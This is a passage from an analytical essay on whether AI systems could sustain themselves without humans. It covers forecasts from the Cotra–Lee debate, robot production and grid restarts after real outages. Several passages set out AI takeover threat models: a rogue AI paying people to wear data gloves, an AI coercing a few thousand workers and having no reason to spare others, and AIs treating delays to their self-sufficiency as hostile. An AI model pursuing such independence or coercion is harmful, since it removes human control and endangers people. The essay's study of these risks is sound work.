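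One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. Critics of the argument have suggested several. They imagine a single human-level AI that runs on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, and needs no grid. Solar panels last about thirty years, and chips may last for decades if their owner keeps them clean and cool, as an AI that couldn't replace them would. Homes and data centres hold a vast stock of spares. The robots can repair each other, and each chip and panel they scavenge can run another copy of the AI.

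The growing population would eventually have to make its own chips, but it could use a much simpler supply chain than ours, which companies have optimised for cost. For example, electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons, uses equipment that is far easier to build than the machines that print today's most advanced chips. It is too slow to compete with those machines, but an AI with no competitors could make up for that by filling enormous warehouses with the equipment.

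This works only if the robots multiply fast enough. Suppose a simple chip industry needs two million robots. Starting from two, that takes twenty doublings. The solar panels last thirty years, so the AI would have to double its robots every eighteen months to finish in time. At one doubling every two years, it would need forty years. It could gain time by keeping some panels in storage, but it would have to start with salvaged parts and no factories.

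Defenders of the original argument answer that the first AIs able to attempt this will probably need large data centres, which depend on the grid. The grid could collapse within days of losing its operators, and the power stations would break down within weeks or months. At least one defender accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, slowly and with difficulty. The most capable models now run in large data centres, so AI Impacts seems right about the present. Its conclusion becomes less secure as capable models get small enough to run on salvaged hardware.

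### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) turned the same thought experiment into a milestone that people could forecast. The AI population must survive and copy itself without people, and Cotra defines that population to include the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain everything.

The milestone requires growth as well as survival. At first the AIs might fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would need more mines, factories and power stations, and later new sources of energy and raw materials. They would also have to protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

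Reaching the milestone takes both ability and deployment, meaning how widely people have already installed AI and robots along the chain. An AI might know exactly how to maintain a power station while human crews still did the work. If those crews all died, the AI might not be able to build robots and get them to the site before the power failed.

Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and toolmakers to race to automate their work as soon as machines can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. People can also control deployment more easily than any other part of the process, since they could keep human crews in the power stations even after robots could replace them.

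In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In the *Asterisk* debate, Lee gave a median forecast of fifty years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance of it never happening.

Yamakawa (2024) gave an earlier and even longer estimate than Lee's. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and concludes that developing them could take more than a century, though human help would speed this up considerably. The difficulty ratings came from asking several language models, so they are little better than rough guesses from 2024, whereas Cotra and Lee at least give reasons that other people can check.

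### Hands and brains

Lee thinks robots still lack adequate bodies. The human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Cotra suspects the robots' AI is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's touch. But robots might be able to use different senses, much as self-driving cars make up for poor vision with lidar, which measures distances by laser.

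Hardware makers are working on both problems. AgiLink, a Chinese company, has produced more than 15,000 dexterous robot hands and advertises a model with touch sensing over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Meta developed a thin glove called Tactus that records the force at a person's fingertips and tracks the hand even when an object hides it from the camera. Clark writes in *Import AI 480* that a rogue AI might pay people to wear such gloves, both to do jobs for it and to supply it with data.

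Robots may not need hands as good as ours. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes that the company Physical Intelligence has used better software to get simple grippers to do high-precision tasks. This favours Cotra's view that brains matter more than hands, at least for factory and warehouse work.

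### Repair and scale

Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. A prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and breaks after a few days falls far short of a human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut. He had seen Starship's sidewalk delivery robots work well and look ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they had not, even though the hardware seemed to need no major breakthrough. Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take ten to twenty years.

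Durability matters because, in the long run, the number of working robots equals the number built each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. Factories making 10 million robots a year could keep 50 million at work if each robot lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

Humanoid robots are nowhere near those numbers, though production is growing quickly. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), citing the market research firm Counterpoint, reports that they shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Counterpoint's count for the first half of the year was over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), but a rival firm's was roughly 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers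 hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

Few of these machines do the kind of work that keeps a data centre running. The rival firm classed more than 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, but Counterpoint attributed most of the recent growth to places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, and said factory and warehouse use was still at the trial stage. In *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*, the IFR ruled out mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term.

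Conventional robots still account for most big orders. Toyota estimates it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, most of which would be ordinary industrial equipment, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). Lee expects this pattern to last, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest, so he would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would be satisfied with any kind of automation that spread along the chain.

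Denain and Rivière worked out how fast production of robots could grow if they suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for force at a joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them, and the current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

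One estimate is that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, so at first people would be building the robots that replace them. The estimate doesn't include robots that help to build other robots, which would speed up production later.

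If factories made 5 to 10 million humanoids a year and each worked for five years, there would be 25 to 50 million by the end of 2035. Cotra thinks it now takes about that many people to sustain the world's AI systems, and the date falls just inside her ten-year forecast. Manufacturing capacity alone doesn't rule out the forecast. But there is almost no margin, because the robots would have to become capable by the end of 2027 and then last for years, which is what Lee doubts.

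### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and an AI that had read all the textbooks would still not know them.

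Cotra answered that automating a Taiwanese engineer's job would be profitable, so companies would train AI systems on it while the engineer was still there to learn from. Cotra added that by then AI systems might be good enough at learning to pick up the job from textbooks and trial and error. Lee wondered how profitable the automation would be if it saved only wages. Collier and Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC cannot keep up with demand and other countries lack people with the right training.

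Toyota is already trying something like Cotra's first answer. Workers there wear devices shaped like a robot's fingers and repeat a task until a wheeled robot called ELEY can do it, according to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*. ELEY learned to fold T-shirts almost perfectly after 1,500 repetitions in two weeks. Toyota has about 18,000 master craftspeople and hopes that robots will eventually teach skills to new workers.

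Folding T-shirts is much easier than keeping a lithography machine in adjustment. The method also works only for tasks that somebody thinks to teach, and Collier pointed out that companies have less reason to teach robots to make the thousands of minor components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time. If she is wrong, a few neglected jobs could keep the whole system dependent on people, as Vinge warned.

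### How few people would be enough

A machine-run world might need people's physical labor long after it stopped needing their expertise. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population that relied on a thousand people to do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee agreed that something like this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way.

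Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people machines would still need. Cotra found it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of people to help them. Lee first said tens of millions, then said he wasn't sure whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. He was thinking of widely scattered jobs that machines might be able to do almost entirely, such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables.

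If 50 million people did the necessary work now and robots took over 99% of it, 500,000 people could do the rest, provided it was all in one place. But if the remaining tasks arose at 5 million separate sites that each needed someone on hand, the machines would need 5 million people, most of them idle most of the time. Cotra's much lower figure requires either robots that hardly ever get stuck or an industry compact enough for a few people to reach all of it.

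Cotra thinks the number of people an AI needs matters a great deal for judging the danger of an AI takeover. An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep most of an economy working. One that needs a few thousand could rely on volunteers or people it had coerced, and would have no practical reason to spare the rest. The earpieces would also remove most of the need for skill, so people who had worked this way for a generation might be unable to do other work.

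### After the machines can manage alone

People could remain useful for some time after they stopped being necessary. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three stages by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the people in it disappeared. Farming today would stop completely, despite its machinery. An industry reaches adequacy, the first stage, when machines can barely produce something on their own. It reaches parity when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can now only make a computer play worse.

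Cotra applies this scale to AI production, which covers the whole chain from power stations to the makers of chip-making tools. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy. Such an AI could survive without people but would produce much less, so it would still have a reason to keep them. That reason would disappear only with AI production supremacy, when people would no longer be worth the cost of feeding them. By then, she adds, every country would rely entirely on automated armed forces, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

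Cotra expects AI research to go through these stages first, reaching adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data, and progress in production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee's objections apply mostly to installing AI and building robots, where faster research helps least.

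Plans for industry on the Moon show which dependencies are likely to last longest, because everything a lunar factory can't make has to arrive by rocket. Clark describes a 2016 paper in which NASA researchers proposed landing between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment on the Moon and letting it expand over six generations of machines. The first would make gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells. Robots would assemble and maintain everything. From the third generation, their frames would be made on the Moon, but their computers, cameras and motors would still come from Earth. Only the sixth generation would make all its own electronics. The researchers expected the expansion to take a few decades.

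In February 2026 Elon Musk gave a much shorter schedule, saying that SpaceX could potentially build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in under ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). By August the company was describing automated lunar factories that would make AI satellites from local aluminium, titanium and silicon, but with chips from Earth, as eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026) reports. Such a factory could keep expanding only as long as people, or machines that had replaced them, kept making chips on Earth.

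Yamakawa suggests that humanity could deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep some bargaining power. But he warns that AI systems intent on surviving might treat the delay as hostile, and it would be expensive for any company or country that tried it alone. Bargaining power also belongs to whoever can withhold the work, which at present means people such as grid engineers and chip technicians much more than humanity in general. For a planner or an AI that cares only about results, this dependence is a good reason to keep those people working and to keep training their successors. An 18-year-old who joined a chip factory today would be 28 at the end of Cotra's ten years and 68 at Lee's median date.

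## How people restart failed systems

Restarting a failed power grid or data centre is harder for engineers than keeping it running, because a working system supplies many of the tools they use to look after it. A power station needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls, and network engineers log in over the network they maintain. When the system fails, those tools fail too. Because of this circular dependence, a restart has to begin with something that works without the system.

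The 2011 commenter was right that people can reboot failed systems, at least on a small scale, because they have done it many times. Whether this is a reason to keep people in the loop depends on what they contributed and whether a machine could have done the same.

### Starting a grid from nothing

A blackout usually leaves the power stations and lines intact, but most of the stations cannot start without outside electricity. After a total blackout, engineers therefore use a procedure called a black start, which begins at the few plants, often hydroelectric, that can start by themselves. At a hydroelectric plant, a battery or a small diesel generator provides enough power to open the gates and magnetise the main generator, and the falling water then turns the turbine.

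Operators then use the plant to energise a nearby line and supply a few customers, which creates an electrical island. The island is fragile because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If demand is higher, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, which in Europe is 50 hertz (cycles per second). Just after somebody connects a new load, the frequency falls at a rate of

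50 × P / (2 × H × S) hertz per second.

P is the size of the new load and S is the capacity of the island's generators. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds those generators could supply their full output using only the energy stored in their spinning parts.

Suppose an island has 100 megawatts (MW) of generators and H is 4 seconds. Connecting a 5 MW neighbourhood makes the frequency fall at about 0.3 hertz per second, which gives the plant's controls some time to let in more water. Connecting a 50 MW town all at once makes the frequency fall ten times as fast, so it would reach 47.5 hertz in 0.8 seconds if the controls did nothing. Spanish rules let generators disconnect below that level, so the island would probably collapse and the operators would have to start again. On a grid 250 times the size, connecting the same town would lower the frequency by only about 0.01 hertz per second.

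Operators use an island's power to start larger stations, then connect more customers, and eventually join the island to its neighbours. Before closing the switch between two islands, they have to match the voltages and frequencies and wait until both currents are rising and falling together. If one island runs at 50 hertz and the other at 49.9, they come into step once every ten seconds. Closing the switch at the wrong moment can shut down both islands or damage a generator.

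### The Iberian blackout

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. According to a timeline from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, the collapse was complete 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation. The voltage had risen too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further.

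Spain's operators were too slow to stop the blackout of 28 April 2025. They switched shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage, on and off by hand. A minute before the collapse, they had connected only about 58% of the reactors' capacity, and they had no time to connect the rest, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

Automatic protection was fast enough, but it guarded against a different danger, a fall in frequency. It cut off customers as designed but made no difference to the outcome, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), Power Magazine's account of the investigators' final report. More than 50 million people lost electricity. The investigators now want operators to automate the reactors.

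Restoring power after the Iberian blackout took hours, so people had time to contribute. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes how Spain first took power from France and Morocco and then started some of its own plants, while Portugal began with two plants of its own and got help from Spain later.

Spain's grid operator had energised a substation near the French border by 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse (Red Eléctrica, 2025). *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, the Spanish government's official investigation, lists the steps that followed. The first customers, around the border town of Irun, got 31 MW at 13:07. Morocco began sending power at 13:04, but the connection dropped out, and operators had to start again in the south at 14:34. By 14:46 every nuclear plant had outside power for the equipment it must run even when its reactor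 is off. The first large thermal unit joined the grid at 15:14, more than two and a half hours after the collapse.

| Time (28–29 April) | Demand supplied in Spain (MW) | Share of expected demand | Power from France (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:07 | 31 | under 1% | 31 |
| 16:30 | 1,905 | 8% | 1,375 |
| 18:30 | 3,943 | 16% | 1,685 |
| 20:30 | 9,146 | 35% | 1,685 |
| 22:30 | 12,751 | 48% | 800 |
| 00:00 | 14,074 | 61% | 312 |
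| 04:00 | 16,552 | 87% | 26 |
| 07:00 | 25,794 | 99.95% | 1,057 |

The recovery sped up once the islands merged. Operators joined the Duero and Basque islands at 17:49 and made four more connections between 18:43 and 19:53. In the hour after 19:30 they restored about 3,600 MW, nearly as much as in the first six hours. Between 22:30 and 04:00 the share of demand that operators could meet rose from 48% to 87%, partly because demand fell as people went to bed. The power they supplied rose by less than a third over the same period.

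Portugal had a harder start because its two self-starting plants, Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, failed at their first attempts and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Operators formed an isolated grid around each plant and reconnected customers in steps of about 5 MW at first, according to *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. REN, the national operator, described in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) how it was working outwards from the two plants and preparing to supply hospitals, security forces, airports and railways first.

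At 18:36 a line from Spain reconnected Portugal to the European grid, and recovery became much faster. By 23:00 Spanish time, 85 of Portugal's 89 substations and about 2.5 million customers had power again, according to REN's *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025). Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00.

pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* reports that the investigators credited the procedures, the fallback plans and the commitment of everyone involved for the recovery. That credit is partly deserved. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout in continental Europe in which rising voltages set off a cascade of disconnections. The plans still worked because a black start begins from a dead grid whatever the cause.

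But many of the local black starts failed. Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas could not build islands and had to wait for power from their neighbours, Power Magazine reports. Distribution companies and power stations lost their telephone systems, although the national operators kept theirs. Solar panels that nobody could see or control upset the balance of the small islands. A faulty circuit breaker kept one line to Portugal out of service for five hours after operators first tried to connect it. The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and telephones that work for at least 24 hours without the public network.

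### Going to the machine

The Iberian operators could still control much of their equipment remotely, but operators in western Ukraine lost that ability in December 2015. Attackers broke into three regional electricity companies, took over the control software and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, describes how the attackers made recovery difficult. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. The power companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

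Those crews could succeed because the equipment still had manual controls and people knew how to use them. Kim Zetter wrote in *Wired* in 2016 that many American systems have no manual backup, so recovering from a similar attack there might take longer. The Ukrainian companies had to keep operating some breakers by hand for months because replacing the damaged control equipment took much longer than restoring power.

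Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was caused by an error during routine maintenance, not an attack. *More details about the October 4 outage*, by Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, explains that an engineer issued a command meant to measure the capacity of the network connecting Facebook's data centres. A bug in the auditing tool let the command through, and it disconnected all the data centres. The company's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew from the internet, as designed.

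Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The engineers' usual remote access had gone down, and so had the separate network that Facebook kept for emergencies. Losing DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and the routers were deliberately hard to alter, even in person.

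Facebook's staff also could not switch everything back on at once. Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and restoring all that load suddenly could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. Connecting too many customers to a small electrical island creates the same problem. The staff had practised bringing back whole data centres in drills, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire network.

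Repairing computers by hand scales badly, as a faulty update showed on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent customers a configuration file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Some of these downloaded the correction after many restarts, but most of the others never stayed on long enough, so someone had to start each one in a limited mode and delete the faulty file.

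If every machine had needed ten minutes of a technician's time, the total would have been about 1.4 million hours. Encrypted disks also required a recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had crashed in the same way. Delta Air Lines had to repair about 40,000 servers and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike took ten days to get about 99% of its customers' Windows machines back online. Almost anyone could learn the repair in a few minutes, so organisations were short of people on site rather than expertise.

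### Overruling the automation

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, was mostly a problem of judgement. It lasted about 15 hours and disrupted thousands of sites and apps, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. The outage began in a system AWS had built to recover from faults automatically.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the fault in detail. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. One program regularly drew up plans for directing DynamoDB's traffic to available servers, and three copies of another program carried them out. AWS ran the copies independently in separate locations so that two could continue if one failed.

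On the night of 19 October, one of the three copies of the software that updated DynamoDB's addresses fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it acted, a newer plan was in place, and it overwrote that one. Another copy was clearing out old plans at that moment and deleted the old plan that had just been applied. This removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's largest region and left the records in a state that none of the copies could correct. The copies ran on independent hardware but shared a design, and the flaw was in how they interacted.

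Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes, but before they could continue they had to repair some internal tools that also depended on DynamoDB. They restored all the addresses after about two and a half hours, which set off another failure. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. It worked so slowly that its attempts expired before they finished and went back in the queue.

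AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues. New virtual servers began to launch successfully again at 05:28. But the network settings the new servers needed arrived late, and automatic health checks wrongly marked some of the servers as broken. The checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off the automatic response at 09:36.

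The customer support site had a similar problem. It switched to another region as designed, and it could have ignored the account-checking system if that system had not responded. But the system returned incorrect responses, so the site locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

People were useful here because they could see that the automation was making things worse and had permission to turn it off. The same systems handle routine faults on a scale that no staff could match, so this isn't a reason to prefer a world without automation. AWS still disabled the faulty DynamoDB automation worldwide until it could correct the flaw. *The Pragmatic Engineer* points out that the company's incident summary did not address why the outage took so long to resolve. *The Register* blamed the departure of experienced staff.

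### What machines could supply instead

The kind of judgement AWS's engineers showed may be the easiest part to automate. In *ITBench* (2025), IBM researchers and colleagues introduced faults into small cloud systems and asked AI agents to diagnose and repair them. The agents resolved fewer than one in seven of the reliability problems. *OpenRCA* (2025) tested diagnosis alone. It gave models the records of 335 failures in three business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements to search. The best model found the cause in about 11% of cases.

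Both benchmarks tested models from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. OpenAI's agents already succeed at most of their tasks in monitoring training runs, which also involves noticing when a complex system has gone wrong. It would be unwise to argue for keeping people in the loop by assuming that machines will stay bad at diagnosis.

A more lasting problem with these benchmarks is that the failure never affects the agent, which runs on healthy computers elsewhere and still has working commands and logs. A test of circular dependence would disable the agent's usual tools and its connection to the model it runs on. Perplexity's AI search engine went offline in the AWS outage because it depended on AWS. An agent hosted in the same place would have been unavailable to the engineers trying to repair AWS.

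Grids already use automatic restoration for smaller faults. When a tree falls on a local line, sensors find the damaged section, and remote-controlled switches isolate it and supply the customers beyond it from another line. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that such systems had cut customers' total time without power by up to about half in some outages. These systems need a live line nearby, so they cannot restore power when every line is dead.

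Machines can also do much of a black start. Power stations commonly use automatic devices to match a generator to the grid and connect it at the right instant. In 2020 ScottishPower energised part of a dead network from a wind farm at Dersalloch, using software that made the turbines imitate a conventional generator. Another British project, Distributed ReStart, designed a controller to balance supply and demand automatically in an isolated part of the grid. The calculations are simple, and a machine can do them faster than a person. The obstacles in Spain and Portugal were mostly generators that failed to start, broken communications and equipment that nobody could observe. A better controller alone would not have fixed those problems.

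Physical access is harder for machines today, for the reasons Lee gave about robots in his debate with Cotra. But a robot stationed at a substation would have an advantage over a crew that had to drive there. It would also need few skills, since closing a breaker or restarting a server is much easier than maintaining a lithography machine. A machine-run world would presumably already have maintenance robots at most important sites.

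It is still unclear whether those robots would work after whatever had stopped everything else. In every case where people had to travel, it helped that they didn't depend on the failed system. A robot with its own battery, a locally stored model and the authority to act without instructions could be just as independent. But Facebook's emergency network was also supposed to be independent, and AWS's three copies were independent in everything except their design. The owner of a million repair robots would have good reasons to give them all the same software and update them together, which is how 8.5 million computers failed on one morning. People are expensive to train and slow to arrive, but a faulty software update can't disable them all overnight.

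People also depend on other systems. The Ukrainian crews needed vehicles and fuel, Facebook's engineers had to get through doors, and the Iberian crews needed telephones. Human restarters would be most useful if their tools did not share the machines' networks and if they had practised working without the machines, because people who can work only through the usual screens cannot restart a system when those screens fail.

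### Help from outside

Each of these failures left most other systems working, even when it affected people around the world. Facebook's engineers could call each other on public telephone networks, and technicians repairing Windows computers could read the instructions on machines that hadn't received CrowdStrike's update. AWS's other regions kept running. The people affected could still get food, transport and spare parts from elsewhere.

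At 16:30, four hours into the blackout, France was supplying 72% of the electricity reaching Spanish customers, and Morocco was supplying some of the rest. If every grid in Europe and North Africa had failed together, operators would have had to rely on self-starting plants, and in this blackout many of the islands they tried to build from such plants did not hold. They might have succeeded after more attempts, but the batteries that run switches and telephones last for hours or perhaps a day or two, so operators gradually lose the equipment they need during a slow restart.

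The cases are therefore good evidence for keeping people who can restart failed systems in a machine-run world that suffers regional failures, but much weaker evidence for keeping them in one that might stop everywhere at once. Portugal came closest to restarting a country's grid without outside power, but the first section it restarted had been running for less than two and a half hours when the line from Spain came back.

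## Whether surviving people could rebuild an industrial civilisation

A black start needs power stations and lines that still work. If a setback destroyed those too, or they rusted while idle, the survivors would have to rebuild. The 2011 commenter and Vinge both thought people could rebuild everything. Leaving aside which disasters would spare the people but not the machines, the only precedent is a single success, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

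### What one success is worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Humanity has built an industrial civilisation once in one attempt, so its chance of doing it again would be 2/3.

Laplace's rule begins by treating every possible chance of success, p, as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. A success is twice as likely if p is 0.8 as it is if p is 0.4. After seeing one success, we should therefore weight each value of p in proportion to p, and the average rises to

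∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3.

That calculation would be right if we had picked a species at random and watched whether it industrialised. But only a species that has already industrialised can ask whether it could do so again, so everyone who asks finds a success in their own past, whether p is one half or one in a billion. Finding that success is equally likely on every hypothesis about p, so the weights should not change and the average stays at 1/2.

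Even the 1/2 comes entirely from the starting assumption. Someone who doesn't know p to within a factor of a million might instead spread their belief evenly over the powers of ten from one in ten billion up to one, which gives an average of about 4%. One success would raise that average to 50% if the success were a fair sample, and leave it at 4% if not.

The physicist Brandon Carter applied this reasoning to the evolution of intelligent life. He calls a step "hard" if the average wait for it is longer than the time available. He wrote in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) that hard steps will usually never happen. But any observers whose existence depended on a hard step will find that it happened.

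Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and some necessary step takes 100 billion years on average. The step will happen on about one planet in twenty, at almost any point in that time. If the step takes 100 trillion years on average, it will happen on one planet in 20,000, but that planet's history will look the same. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this for a chain of steps. However improbable the steps are assumed to be, the evidence available to observers never rules out that assumption.

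Some philosophers would restore the 2/3 because they accept the self-indication assumption, which says we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If many planets have intelligent species, the number that industrialise is proportional to p, so on this assumption we should weight by p. A planner who wants to rely on the 2/3 would have to accept the assumption, which is controversial partly because it favours almost any theory that fills the universe with observers.

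Rebuilding would be a much smaller task than the one Carter considered, because life and language would not have to evolve again. Survivors would only have to repeat what people have done since the last ice age, and there is better evidence about that.

### Steps that people took more than once

The selection effect guarantees that observers will see one occurrence of each step they depend on, but it doesn't guarantee a second. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* uses this to rule out candidate hard steps that occurred more than once, since two occurrences of a hard step would be "unlikely in the extreme". If a step happens 0.01 times on average in the time available, and it has happened once, the chance that it happened again is about 0.5%. If it happens five times on average, the chance is about 97%.

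Farming easily passes this test. People in several parts of the world began to farm independently, within about 5,000 years of each other, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who had researched recovery from collapse before her podcast interview about METR's findings. Complex societies also pass. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, notes that China, Europe and the Americas each went from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society, at least partly in isolation from one another.

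The origins of farming shared one cause, because they all came after the climate warmed and settled down about 11,700 years ago. By then, modern humans had lived without farming for 200,000 years or more. The repeated origins are good evidence that people will take up farming when the climate allows it, but not that the climate after a catastrophe would allow it.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about evolution in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that humans may have appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, rather than because any step was improbable. They offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's view and don't claim to have refuted him.

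The time a step took is also evidence, provided that slower attempts would still have left someone to notice them. In Carter's argument they would not, because the brightening Sun will make the Earth unfit for complex life in roughly a billion years. Industrialisation had no such obvious deadline. If farmers had needed 100,000 years to industrialise, their descendants could still have looked back and asked how likely it had been.

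People took about 10,000 years to get from farming to industry. If the average wait were a million years, the chance of industry appearing that soon would be only about 1%, so very long waits look unlikely. This argument is weaker if the mild climate of the past 10,000 years was about to end, because industry would then have had to appear before the climate changed.

### Why industry began only once

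In *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, Karim Jebari (2019) concluded that we have reason to expect survivors to recover farming, but not much reason to expect them to recover industry. Many societies invented farming independently, but only one industrialised by itself. China and Bengal did not, although they seemed to have most of the ingredients that historians list, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, so Jebari thought industrialisation may have been a matter of luck.

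An obvious reply to Jebari's contrast between farming and industry is that British industry spread too fast for anyone else to invent it independently. By the eighteenth century, ships were carrying goods and ideas around the world, whereas the first farmers had thousands of years to develop farming before they heard of anyone else's. If three other regions were each going to industrialise independently after an average wait of 1,000 years, and British methods reached all of them within a century, the chance that none had started by then would be about 74%. We would therefore probably see a single origin even if industry were fairly easy to invent. This greatly weakens Jebari's contrast, but it is not evidence that industry was easy to invent.

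Societies that came close to industrialising before Britain can be used to argue either that industrialisation would be likely to happen again or that it would not. Rodriguez describes how China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing with type and water-powered textile machines, and how its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Imperial Rome had growing trade, rising coal production and property rights. Some historians think a large market of people with money to spend was enough for an industrial revolution, and that Rome and China were unlucky. Others think it also needed the resources of a colonial empire. A third group adds institutions and a culture that rewarded invention, and so sees Britain as more of a special case.

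In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) uses Carter's model to identify at least six hard steps that industrialisation required, including a large enough population, education, smaller families, suitable institutions, a scientific culture and cheap energy.

In Carter's model, the chance of having completed k hard steps by time t is proportional to tᵏ. Naudé fits a curve of that shape to the standard estimates of world GDP from year 1 to 1700 and gets a k of 0.6, which is about one step. Naudé keeps the six steps anyway and recalculates the GDP figures to match.

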